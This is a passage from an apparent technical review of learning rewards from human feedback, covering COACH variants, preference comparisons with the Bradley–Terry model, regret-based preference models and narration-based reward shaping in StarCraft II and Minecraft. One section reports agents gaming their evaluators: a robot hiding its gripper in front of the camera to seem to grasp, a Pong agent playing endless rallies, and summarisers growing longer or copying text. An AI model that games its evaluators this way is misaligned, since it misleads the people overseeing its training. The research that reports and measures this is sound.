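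These tests show that the method can work on a real robot, but not that lay trainers can use it. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew what each button did to the traces. Specialists had also written image features for the colours of the ball and the cylinder, and chosen the decay rates and the assumed delay.

### Deep COACH in Minecraft

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, replaced those hand-written features with a neural network so that an agent could learn from the screen in the game Minecraft. As in Deep TAMER, an autoencoder first learned to compress images, here using 10,000 from random play. Their method, Deep COACH, stores each feedback signal with up to ten of the steps that led to it and trains on these short histories repeatedly. The agent's policy may have changed since a history was recorded, so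 the software weights each step by how likely the agent is to take that action now relative to when it was recorded.

The researchers also worried that trainers would give up if their feedback had no visible effect. They therefore added a term to the update that keeps the action probabilities close to equal, and had the agent always take the most probable action. A few feedback signals are then enough to change what it does. For comparison, they gave the original COACH the same compressed images, but not the extra term or further neural network layers. That agent sometimes favored one action so strongly that no amount of feedback could change its choice.

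In the first task, the agent had to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER reached it reliably after a few runs, but the original COACH did not. In the second, the agent had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. This is awkward to express as a reward, because an agent that earned points at each corner could keep earning them by standing in one. Deep COACH learned to patrol, with occasional lapses that it usually corrected. Deep TAMER stopped often, and in some trials it lost the behavior it had learned and never recovered.

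Training took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals. The trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved, which is consistent with diminishing returns. But both trainers were among the researchers and knew the theory, and they had slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed to have time to react. The study included only five trials of the first task and three of the second. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with untrained users to future work.

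### Three meanings of zero

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) compares algorithms under three kinds of feedback that a trainer might give, which differ even in what a 0 means.

| Kind of feedback | What the trainer scores | Meaning of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | What this step earns in itself | This step earned nothing |
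| Policy | 1 if the action is the one the trainer wants, otherwise 0 | That was wrong |
| Advantage | How far the action improves on the agent's usual behaviour | No better or worse than usual |

They found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy under reward or policy feedback because its updates leave out the discount factor. Suppose one route gives rewards of 4 and then 10, and another gives 10 and then 0. At γ = 0.5 the first is worth 9 and the second 10, but COACH would choose the first because its undiscounted total is 14 and the second's is 10. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γ raised to the number of steps since the run began, and it uses a trace that does not fade. They proved that it converges under all three kinds of feedback.

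With a trace that never fades, every signal also counts towards all the earlier actions in the run, which is how the agent learns about delayed rewards. If the feedback is the true advantage, later signals average zero under the agent's current policy, so they add noise to the credit for an earlier action but do not bias it.

The proof for policy feedback assumes that an agent following the trainer's wishes collects 1 + γ + γ² + … without end, so any mistake can only lower the total. This assumption fails if opening the ten-stage lock ends the run. At γ = 0.99, ten correct presses are worth about 9.6, far less than the old loop with one deliberate mistake per lap. So someone has to keep giving feedback after the goal or hide the end of the run from the agent, as Knox and Stone did.

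Shah and colleagues also tested E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on a 10-by-10 grid with policy, reward and advantage feedback, averaging ten agents per combination. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did well with policy feedback, which gives the best action in every state the highest score. It did badly with reward feedback because it looks only at immediate scores, so it cannot tell a useful step from a useless one when both earn 0. It also had difficulty with advantage feedback, although Shah and colleagues note that it handled this kind well in other experiments. Q-learning is not proven to work with advantage feedback, because the scores change whenever the policy does.

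TAMER can therefore look good or bad depending on what trainers mean by the numbers they give, and they do not all mean the same thing. In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, the 15 people who praised correct moves and punished wrong ones gave something close to policy feedback. The 16 who praised every step onto the path gave feedback that fits none of the three kinds. Zhang and colleagues also describe some trainers who mostly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, others who mostly punish, and some who do very little of either. A trainer's approach can also depend on whether they have trained a pet.

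Designers who keep scores instead of asking for comparisons can try to settle what the feedback means in their instructions to trainers. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Thomas Cederborg and others told trainers that the agent would take silence as either approval or disapproval. The instruction changed what trainers meant by silence, and the agent had to interpret the silence accordingly to perform well.

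## Choosing between two clips: teaching a simulated robot to backflip

A trainer who only picks the better of two attempts doesn't have to decide what a score of 0 means. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method based on such comparisons. A person watches two video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. Software fits a reward model to these choices, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent using the model's output as the reward.

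The researchers wanted non-experts to be able to teach tasks that they can recognise but not demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with a body very unlike a human's. They also wanted to save people's time. A COACH agent learns only while its trainer is giving feedback, and an agent may need thousands of hours of practice to play an Atari game well. With a reward model, people judge less than 1% of what the agent does.

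### From choices to rewards

Three processes run at once. The agent acts and adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward. Software selects pairs of clips from its behaviour and sends them to a person. The reward model, a neural network, trains on the person's choices. The person can also call a tie. If they answer "can't tell", the software discards the pair.

A choice shows which clip is better but not by how much, so the software needs a rule that connects choices to numbers. Christiano and colleagues used the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

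e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Suppose the sums are 2.0 and 1.0. The model gives clip 1 a probability of 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. The *loss*, which training minimizes, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the person picks clip 2, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and the network changes its predictions more. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, with a loss of 0.81. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

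People sometimes press the wrong key, so the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random. Without this assumption, one wrong key press on a pair with predicted sums of 12 and 2 would add 10 to the loss, as much as 32 correct answers on the pair above. The assumption keeps the probability of every answer at 5% or higher, so the loss from a single answer never exceeds about 3.

Only the difference between the sums matters, so sums of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. A trainer who chooses between clips therefore can't give too much reward, as most TAMER trainers did. But the choices can't show whether every step should earn a little more or a little less, which matters if a run can end early. If the agent gets a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal, adding 2 to every step makes it avoid the goal forever, although every comparison between clips of equal length stays the same. Christiano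 and colleagues set the average predicted reward to zero and removed early endings from their tasks. They also removed early endings because a run that stops when the robot falls over gives the agent information about the task that no person supplied.

To decide which pairs to show, the software trained three reward models on different random samples of the choices. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those for which the three models' predictions differed most. This was a rough method, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

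### Nine hundred comparisons for a backflip

The best-known experiment used Hopper, a simulated leg that normally learns to hop forwards. The agent learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent practised for about 70 simulated hours in the meantime.

OpenAI also published a reward function that the researchers had written by hand for the same trick. In words, it is

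backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor effort + 0.05 × backward speed).

Writing this reward took two hours. Someone had to know which of the robot's readings measured its spin, decide that height and effort should multiply the spin rather than add to it, and choose three weights. The robot learned to flip with this reward, but OpenAI calls the flip "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from comparisons.

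That comparison is striking but loose. The researchers judged the elegance themselves and gave no measurements, and the hour of comparisons leaves out the work of building the system. They also made the comparisons themselves, so the backflip does not show that a lay trainer could teach it. They made the comparisons for two other new behaviours too. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an agent in the racing game *Enduro* learned from about 1,300 to stay level with other cars, although changes of scenery disrupted this.

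### Robots and Atari games

Lay trainers did take part in the larger tests, on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. These tasks already had a reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to grade it. Contractors unfamiliar with the tasks and the algorithm compared the clips, except on two robot tasks, where one of the researchers did. To separate human error from the limits of the method, the researchers also trained agents on comparisons made by software that always picked the clip with the higher hidden reward.

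On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as effective as synthetic ones to equally effective, depending on the task. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to assign reward to behaviour that usually leads to the true reward, which is a kind of shaping.

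The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic comparisons, agents matched or came close to ordinary training in *BeamRider* and *Pong*, but they never caught up in *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*. The 5,500 human comparisons per game often worked only as well as the 3,300 synthetic ones. In *Qbert*, the agent trained on human comparisons could not get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

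In *Enduro*, the agent trained on human comparisons beat one that the same algorithm had trained on the game's score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes a car, so it rarely gets any points, but the contractors preferred clips in which the agent was getting closer to overtaking. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human comparisons beat synthetic ones because the contractors had been told to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The hidden reward also had a bonus for standing upright, but it was less useful. Each human result comes from a single run, so luck may explain some of the smaller gaps.

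### What the contractors were told

The contractors had to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events they could see. Before judging an Atari game, they played it for five minutes. They had to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including how many lives it had left.

The robot instructions went further. For Hopper, the contractors had to prefer the robot whose centre moved further to the right, and if the two were about equal, the one whose centre was higher. For Ant, standing upright came first and speed broke ties. These instructions are reward functions written in plain English, without weights. The contractors didn't need to understand the algorithm, but a specialist had already decided what counted as progress and which criterion came first.

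The researchers estimated that people took about five hours to make 5,000 comparisons, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari agent cost about $25.

### Fooling the reward model and the person

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have judged. To test this, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, when the agent was still playing badly. In *Pong*, an agent trained with the resulting reward model sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played endless rallies that repeated the same shots. Asking for new comparisons throughout training lets people rate such behaviour poorly.

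This helps only if people can see the fault. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. An evaluator who didn't notice this would have kept rewarding it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

Comparisons have since become a standard way to train language models, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls them the engine of that training. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, people preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on comparisons to those from one with 12 billion trained only on examples. But people's habits cause similar trouble in language models. People in that study also liked longer summaries, and the models came to write the longest ones allowed.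 OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that people comparing summaries favoured sentences copied from the original text, so the model learned to copy.

### How people judge a clip

The formula assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip, but they may also consider where the agent is heading. Suppose again that the agent gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips add up to −2, so the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, although most people would surely pick the first.

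Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. The regret of one step is

V*(s) − Q*(s, a),

where V* is the highest return available from the state, and Q* is the highest return available after taking action a there. It is the advantage from COACH with its sign reversed and the best policy in place of the agent's current one. A step towards the goal has no regret. A step away has a regret of 2, one for the wasted step and one for the step needed to undo it. The two clips therefore have regrets of 0 and 4, and putting minus the regret into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first clip a probability of 98%.

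To test the idea, the researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid. After removing those who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. They compared the average loss under each assumption.

| Assumption about people's choices | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
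| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret fits people's choices better than summed reward does, but not well. A model would get a loss of 0.57 by giving each choice people made a probability of about 57%. Assuming regret led to near-perfect driving more often, mainly when there were few comparisons to learn from. With about 180 choices or more, both assumptions always produced near-perfect agents. The researchers had collected some of those choices specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

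*Residual Reward Models* (2025) also suggests that people don't simply add up rewards. In that study, five volunteers compared clips of robots with each clip's return displayed above it. In some pairs, most still preferred the clip with the lower return because the robot in the higher-return clip looked clumsy.

If people judge clips by regret but the reward model is trained as if they judged by summed reward, it learns something closer to each action's advantage relative to the best one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this mistake, which can be surprisingly harmless because shaping with a perfect potential would give the agent the same rewards, with 0 for the best action in each state. But people's choices don't determine the constant added to every reward, so if the learned values are slightly too high, an agent may loop instead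 of finishing.

Using regret means assuming that people can recognise good decisions, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. The software must also estimate the best possible return for every reward function it considers, which takes much more computation than adding up rewards.

### Changing the question instead of the formula

Designers can try to get people to judge as the formula assumes, instead of fitting the formula to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). In one experiment they showed each clip's summed reward or regret next to it. In others they taught people to calculate one of these figures, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage people to judge by summed reward,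 and which path reflected "better decision-making" to encourage them to judge by regret.

| Change | People per group | Clear shift towards summed reward? | Clear shift towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figure | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Yes, but small | No |

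Displaying the number is only a demonstration, because software could calculate it only if it already had the reward. Teaching people to calculate regret is practical but tiring, and those who had learned to do it in one game and then had to learn a second reported more trouble concentrating. There is a reason to change the formula after all, because in the second game the choices of people who had no teaching matched regret better than the choices of people taught to use summed reward matched summed reward.

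The researchers interpret their results as showing that the learned rewards generally improved too, except in the group taught to calculate summed reward and tested in the same game. That group's choices followed the formula closely, but the reward learned from them was worse than the one learned from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the limits on what people's choices can reveal about the reward when they are based on summed reward.

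Someone may also prefer the clip in which the agent made the most *progress*, counting both the reward in the clip and how much the agent's prospects improved. In a game without chance, judging by progress gives the same answers as judging by regret. With chance, the answers can differ. For example, winning the lottery is progress, even if buying the ticket was a bad decision. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked people which path they would "prefer to start with", to encourage them to judge by progress. The answers moved significantly towards regret instead.

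### Getting more from a person's time

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and less if the answer is predictable. If the reward model gives one answer a 90% probability, the choice carries about 0.47 bits on average. Ranking ten clips can take 22 or more comparisons, while a single rating from 1 to 10 could in principle carry 3.3 bits.

Designers can try to choose more informative pairs of clips, and *CRED* (2026) tested a method for doing so with 25 people. The method learned more accurate rewards than two other methods in a navigation task, but in a tabletop task it was clearly more accurate than only one of them. Designers can also show more clips at once. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts compared either pairs or whole groups of clips for 21 minutes. With groups, they gave 86.7% more preferences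 on average and made slightly fewer errors (10.8% against 12.8%). The resulting agents were better in seven of ten sessions, which could easily happen by chance.

Ratings would carry more information if people used them consistently. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they had found it much harder for people to give consistent scores. On the robot tasks, comparisons also worked better than even perfect scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither was consistently better. More recently, the eight people who rated clips for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) generally did not find rating difficult, and their ratings trained agents almost as well as simulated ratings did.

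Demonstrations carry far more detail than comparisons but can take more effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared 12 people who answered questions about preferences with an earlier group of 12 who corrected a robot by moving it by hand. On a standard workload questionnaire, the average score for physical demand was 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for moving the robot, with no sign that the questions took more mental effort. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, in theory, comparisons can also narrow down the reward further, because a demonstration shows only that one route is better than others from the same starting point, while comparisons can rank any two routes. This advantage depends on having enough comparisons to cover the possible routes.

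In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of feedback on the same ten tasks, including robot control and motorway driving. The six kinds were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the tasks. The two kinds based on groups usually did best, though demonstrations did best on a swimming robot. Checking the reward models alone would not have identified the best kind of feedback, because a model that closely matched the true reward did not necessarily train a better agent.

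Software, not people, produced all the feedback in this test from the true reward or from expert agents, and added random errors in some experiments. The scores for groups of situations were the least affected by these errors, but each score was the average true reward over one of 10,000 clusters of robot states and actions. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be difficult to collect in practice. A person can easily say which of two robots is closer to doing a backflip, but would struggle to put an average value on a set of joint angles.

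## Narration in StarCraft II: commands turned into rewards

A trainer who only compares clips cannot suggest what the agent should try next. People usually teach each other with words, and Waytowich, Barton and colleagues, a team based at the US Army Research Laboratory, tried to use words for reward shaping. In *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States* (2019), they trained a neural network to link commands to situations in the game. They used this network to reward an agent in *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands* (2019).

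*Narration* is meant to open reward shaping to people who don't know the agent's programming and can't change it, because its developers imagine a future in which agents work alongside people of all sorts. Instead of changing the source code, such a person would give the agent a sequence of suggestions in ordinary language. The method extends one that Kaplan and colleagues tried on an Atari game in 2017.

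### A game about building marines

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, put up buildings and train armies in real time. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues released seven small practice games based on it with their 2017 paper, *StarCraft II*. In BuildMarines, which they considered the most strategically demanding, the agent starts with a base and a few workers and earns a point for each marine (a basic soldier) it trains before time runs out. It has to build workers, collect resources, build supply depots (which raise the number of units it can have), build barracks, and then train marines.

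An agent that acted at random averaged less than one marine per game. The best agent that Vinyals and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning averaged 6 after 600 million steps. A DeepMind game tester at novice level averaged 138, and a professional player averaged 133.

Waytowich and colleagues chose this game because its reward is sparse, and they called it an open challenge for the best reinforcement learning algorithms. That description was already out of date, because *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had reported two agents that averaged 120 and 123 marines without help from language. But those agents trained for 10 billion steps, so a method that learned from far less experience would still have been useful.

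The narration consisted of five commands in a fixed order: select a worker, build a supply depot, build the barracks, click on the barracks, and train a marine. Two of these are just mouse clicks that the agent has to make before it can order a building or train a marine, so the narrator needed to know the game's controls as well as its strategy. None of the commands was to build more workers, although the researchers put that first in their description of the task.

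### Words and game states in one space

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents something, chosen so that similar things get similar lists. Waytowich and colleagues trained a network, which they call a *mutual-embedding model*, to turn a command and a game state into lists of 256 numbers each, so that software can measure how far apart the two lists are.

Word2vec first gives each word in a command a vector of 128 numbers. Words that people use in similar ways, such as "construct" and "build", get similar vectors. An LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time, then combines the word vectors into a single embedding for the command.

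The network's game input consists of 20 images of 64 by 64 values, 13 of the screen and seven of the map, plus 13 other measurements such as the agent's resources. Convolutional networks, which pick out local patterns in images, process the screen and the map, and a further layer merges the results with the other measurements. Finishing a depot is a change from one frame to the next, so the researchers gave the network two successive frames at a time.

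Training uses pairs of a game state and a command. The loss for each pair is

(‖Xs − Xc‖ − y)²,

where Xs is the embedding of the state, Xc is the embedding of the command, and ‖Xs − Xc‖ is the straight-line distance between them. The label y is 0 or 1 depending on whether the two match. The full formula averages this over all pairs and adds a small penalty for large network weights.

The value of y must be 0 for matching pairs and 1 for mismatched ones, although the papers do not specify this. Suppose the agent has just finished a depot and the game state is at a distance of 0.3 from the command "build a supply depot". If y = 0 for a match, the loss is 0.09, and training reduces it by bringing the two closer. If y = 1 for a match, the loss is 0.49, and training pushes them apart until the distance reaches 1, so the agent would earn its depot bonus for nearly anything except building a depot.

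This also means that the loss pushes mismatched pairs only towards a distance of 1, although the papers describe it as pushing them as far apart as possible. The researchers counted a pair as a match if its distance was below 0.5, halfway between the two targets.

### Where the examples came from

The network needed many game states labeled with the command each one satisfied. Waytowich and colleagues considered having people play the game, or watch an agent play, and save each state that satisfied a command. They decided that this would take too much effort, so they let an agent play at random and wrote rules to label the resulting states. The rule for "build a supply depot" counted the supply depot pixels on the screen, and an increase meant that the agent had built one.

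This gave 10,000 states for each of the five commands, or 50,000 matching pairs. The researchers added 50,000 mismatched pairs and 50,000 states that satisfied no command, for a total of 150,000 samples. They trained on 100,000 of these, used 25,000 to decide when to stop training, and kept 25,000 for testing.

The network classified 95.6% of the training samples correctly but only 80.4% of the test samples. Two thirds of all the samples were not matches, so always answering "no match" would have scored about 67%. In the papers' plots of the embeddings, each command lies within a cluster of the matching game states, but these plots use the training samples, on which the network was more accurate.

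Random play can supply examples only of things that happen by accident. A random agent would need about 20 million presses to open the ten-stage lock 10,000 times, and 21 billion if the lock had twenty stages. For a task with a long chain of steps, someone would have to provide examples of the later steps in another way.

### One command, from text to bonus

In the second paper, the agent receives the list of commands and works through them in order. When it reaches "build a supply depot", the network embeds the text. At every step, the network also embeds the current game state, and the software measures the distance between the two embeddings. Once the distance drops below a threshold, the software marks the command as done, adds a bonus to the agent's reward and moves on to "build the marine barracks".

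The order of the list gives some protection against the loops that trapped the bicycle agent. Building a second depot straight away earns no bonus, because the next bonus is for a barracks. However, the bonus is not a difference between potentials, so the 1999 theorem does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

The scheme also depends heavily on how often the network raises a false alarm. If it wrongly reported a finished depot in a random 20% of states, the agent would collect its bonus after about five steps on average, usually without having built anything. The test accuracy does not rule this out, because it counts false alarms and missed depots together. But the agent did learn, so the errors during play must have been rarer or less random. One error the researchers could see in their plots was confusing building a depot with building a barracks, and a bonus for the wrong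 one still rewards progress.

The agent also receives both embeddings as extra inputs, so it can take into account which command is current and how close the game state is to satisfying it.

### Ninety million steps

Waytowich and colleagues compared the narrated agent with two others: one with no shaping, and a *subtask* agent that received a bonus from hand-written code whenever it completed one of the five steps. All three used the same learning algorithm and settings and trained for 90 million steps.

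| Agent | Marines per game, early in training | Marines per game, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 10 to 12 | about 5 |
| Hand-written subtask bonuses | 30 to 35 | over 30 |
| Narration | 25 to 30 | over 30 |

Both kinds of shaping made a large difference. The subtask agent improved faster at first, then levelled off. The narrated agent kept improving slowly and overtook it after about 70 million steps.

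The researchers conclude that narration outperformed traditional shaping, but language may not be the reason. The narrated agent received the embeddings as extra inputs, while the subtask agent had no information about which step it should be working on. Testing whether language itself helped would have required a subtask agent that also received the number of the current step, from 1 to 5.

Neither shaped agent played well by human standards. Thirty marines is less than a quarter of the novice's total and about a quarter of the 2018 agents' scores, though those agents had over a hundred times as many training steps. The commands may be part of the reason. They cover everything needed to produce one marine, but a high score also depends on a bigger workforce, and a better narrator might have added the missing command "build more workers".

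### The detector problem

Adding the command "build more workers" would have required a specialist. The network could link a command to game states only after training on labelled examples, and the labels came from hand-written rules. Someone would have had to write a new rule, generate thousands of new examples and train the network again.

The same rules labelled the examples and determined the subtask agent's bonuses. Before a narrator could say "build a supply depot", a programmer had to write code to detect a new depot, and that code could have been used to reward the agent directly. The narrated version needed that code plus a dataset and a neural network. Its training data therefore required expert knowledge of the task and of programming, which is Waytowich and colleagues' objection to subtask rewards.

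This is the *detector problem*. A person can describe a subgoal in words without having software that can recognise when the agent has reached it. The locksmith who could hear the lock click had the same problem.

Specialists also made most of the other decisions. They chose the subgoals, their order and the learning algorithm's settings, and they limited the agent to the smallest set of actions the task needs. The game's map already limits the actions, and Vinyals and colleagues warn that learning to produce marines would be much harder without that limit.

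No lay person took part in either study. The researchers had a random agent play the games, used rules to label them, and wrote the commands themselves. They also prepared the narration as a fixed list before training, so nobody watched the agent and commented on what it was doing.

The second paper tests whether the agent can cope with new wordings. The researchers wrote an alternative for each command and trained a new agent with these alternatives, without retraining the embedding network.

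In the new versions, "select" became "choose", "build" became "construct" in both building commands, "click on" became "left click", and "train" became "prepare".

The agent reached 25 to 30 marines, somewhat fewer than with the original commands but about five times as many as without shaping. A person could reword a command and still get a useful reward without changing the code, which was not possible with the hand-written bonuses.

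The test was easy, though, because every alternative keeps the original noun. Even so, "choose a worker unit" fell in an ambiguous region between clusters. The researchers chose alternatives that felt natural to them, but they already knew the originals. Someone who had not seen the original list might say "you're going to run out of room for soldiers", which names neither the building nor the action.

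Using rules was a reasonable shortcut for an experiment. It let the researchers check that the rest of the method worked before spending money on human labels, and they acknowledge that for some tasks nobody could write such rules. But the experiment doesn't show whether the network would learn from labels that people provide. At five seconds per label, a person would need about 69 hours to label the 50,000 matching states, and the labels would contain mistakes that the rule-based ones did not.

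As a remedy, Waytowich and colleagues propose having human observers describe StarCraft II matches, much as another team had paid crowd workers to describe simulated drone flights. The descriptions would also be more varied than five fixed commands. Waytowich and colleagues suggest replacing word2vec, which gives a word the same vector wherever it appears, with a language model such as BERT, which takes the surrounding words into account.

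### Labels from people who talk while they work

A year earlier, Tung, Harley and Fragkiadaki had obtained labels without writing a rule for each subgoal (*Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations*, 2018). A person wearing a head-mounted camera and microphone moved household objects around and described what they were doing, with sentences such as "I am placing the cup on the opening of the bottle". Speech recognition software transcribed the narration, and the researchers corrected its occasional mistakes by hand.

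The timing of the speech supplied the labels. If someone describes putting an orange in a bowl while doing it, the orange is in the bowl at the end of that stretch of video but not at the beginning. The last few frames therefore served as examples of the described result, and the first few as counterexamples. Both sets show the same objects in the same room, so the software can tell them apart only by how the objects are arranged.

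The software scores how well an image matches a sentence by splitting the sentence into two objects and a relation, finding the objects in the image and assessing their relative positions. Tung and colleagues started with a network trained on ordinary captioned photographs. On a test with computer-generated images, it recognised "in" well but did worse than guessing on "left", "right" and "behind", averaging 51%. After further training on 14 narrated demonstrations, from about ten minutes of video, the average rose to 92%.

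They then used these detectors to train a simulated robot arm to put objects into containers. With a hand-coded reward, the arm succeeded in 96% of trials with familiar objects and 78% with new ones. With the learned reward, it did nearly as well with familiar objects (88%) but clearly worse with new ones (50%). When the arm's policy used the raw camera image, the source of the reward mattered less, but the arm performed worse overall.

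The whole task took only five moves, but a reward for the final arrangement alone was too sparse. With a perfect detector that gave a reward only on success, training failed for anything longer than two moves. To make the reward dense, the researchers put 3D models of the two objects into a physics simulator, tried many random arrangements and kept the one that the detector scored highest. The arm then received more reward the closer it brought its object to that position.

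A new demonstration therefore needed no new code, as long as it showed one object in some position relative to another. But the system depended on a great deal of earlier specialist work, including detectors for 3,000 types of object, a program to analyse sentences, the simulator and the 3D models. The demonstrators also tried to help the machine by naming the objects, explaining the outcomes and using deliberate gestures. People who had not thought about what the software needed might have said much less.

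Words and demonstrations can also clarify each other. *Masked IRL* (2025) gives the example of a person who moves a robot's arm around a laptop and says "Stay away". The movement alone could have many explanations, and the words alone don't specify what to avoid. Together, they show that the robot should keep away from the laptop.

### Thirty-three years of Minecraft

Later language research in StarCraft II has mostly used language to choose the agent's behaviour rather than to supply a reward. According to *TacticCraft* (2025), researchers have had language models make strategic decisions from a text version of the game or write code for combat. In *Adaptive Command* (2025), a language model adjusts a pre-written strategy in response to a person's commands.

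Researchers later applied the idea of learning rewards from narration to Minecraft, a game in which players explore a world of blocks, gather materials and build things. For *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) collected more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos that players had already made for one another, totaling 33 years of play and 2.2 billion words.

They took 640,000 clips from these, each 16 seconds long, with the words the player spoke during the clip. They trained a model called MineCLIP to give a clip a high score when it is paired with its own transcript and a low score when it is paired with another clip's. As with the mutual-embedding model, one network processes the text and another the images. But the labels come from players who happened to talk about what was on the screen, so nobody had to write rules for recognising things such as cows.

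During training, the researchers give the agent a goal in words, such as milking a cow, and MineCLIP scores how well the agent's last 16 frames match it. The table compares success rates for agents trained with this reward, with a hand-written dense reward, and with a reward for success alone.

| Task | MineCLIP | Hand-written | Success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0% |
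| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Fight a pigman | 1.6% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Fight an enderman | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| **Average** | **37.2%** | **44.6%** | **7.2%** |

Narration was far better than a sparse reward. Fan and colleagues call it competitive with the hand-written rewards because a statistical test found no significant difference. But the test covered only eight tasks, with gaps of 35 to 40 points in both directions, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The hand-written rewards also had the advantage of using information from inside the game that was unavailable to MineCLIP.

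Players who narrate their games are probably the largest group of lay people ever to contribute to a reward, although they did not know they were doing so. They also had no chance to correct the agent if, for example, they saw it failing to shear a sheep.

Using the model still required work from specialists. On all eight tasks, Fan and colleagues added a reward for success, which the game's software detected. Narration meant for other players was also poor training data. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) found that most of the videos contained footage irrelevant to the game's basic concepts, and that the words often did not match the picture. The researchers had to filter the data to get a clean set of 640,000 clips.

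The raw scores also needed adjusting before they could serve as a reward. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) averages MineCLIP's score over 50 steps, subtracts 21 and multiplies the result by 0.005. An average score of 31 gives a reward of 0.05, compared with 1 for obtaining the item the agent was sent to find. The agent receives this reward only when the score reaches a new high for the run, so it can't collect more reward by repeatedly approaching a sheep and backing away. Choosing these numbers and anticipating that behavior takes the same knowledge of the learner as ordinary shaping.

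Fan and colleagues also suggest returning to narration by describing a task as a list of steps. They had a language model write such lists for some tasks. To bring a pig into another world, for example, the player finds a pig, attaches a lead to it and takes it through a portal. MineCLIP could score the agent on each step in turn, as the StarCraft II system did with its five commands, but Fan and colleagues did not test this.

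Such a system would need to know when to move on to the next step. A language model can sometimes judge this. In *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL* (2024), the model reads a description of what just happened and decides whether the agent has reached a subgoal, but someone has to write the software that turns the game into text. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses a language model to supply both subgoals in ordinary language and the potentials for potential-based shaping. Users must still provide a function that reports whether each subgoal is complete. In StarCraft II, the pixel counts were used for this.

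## Sentences from crowd workers: Montezuma's Revenge and other games

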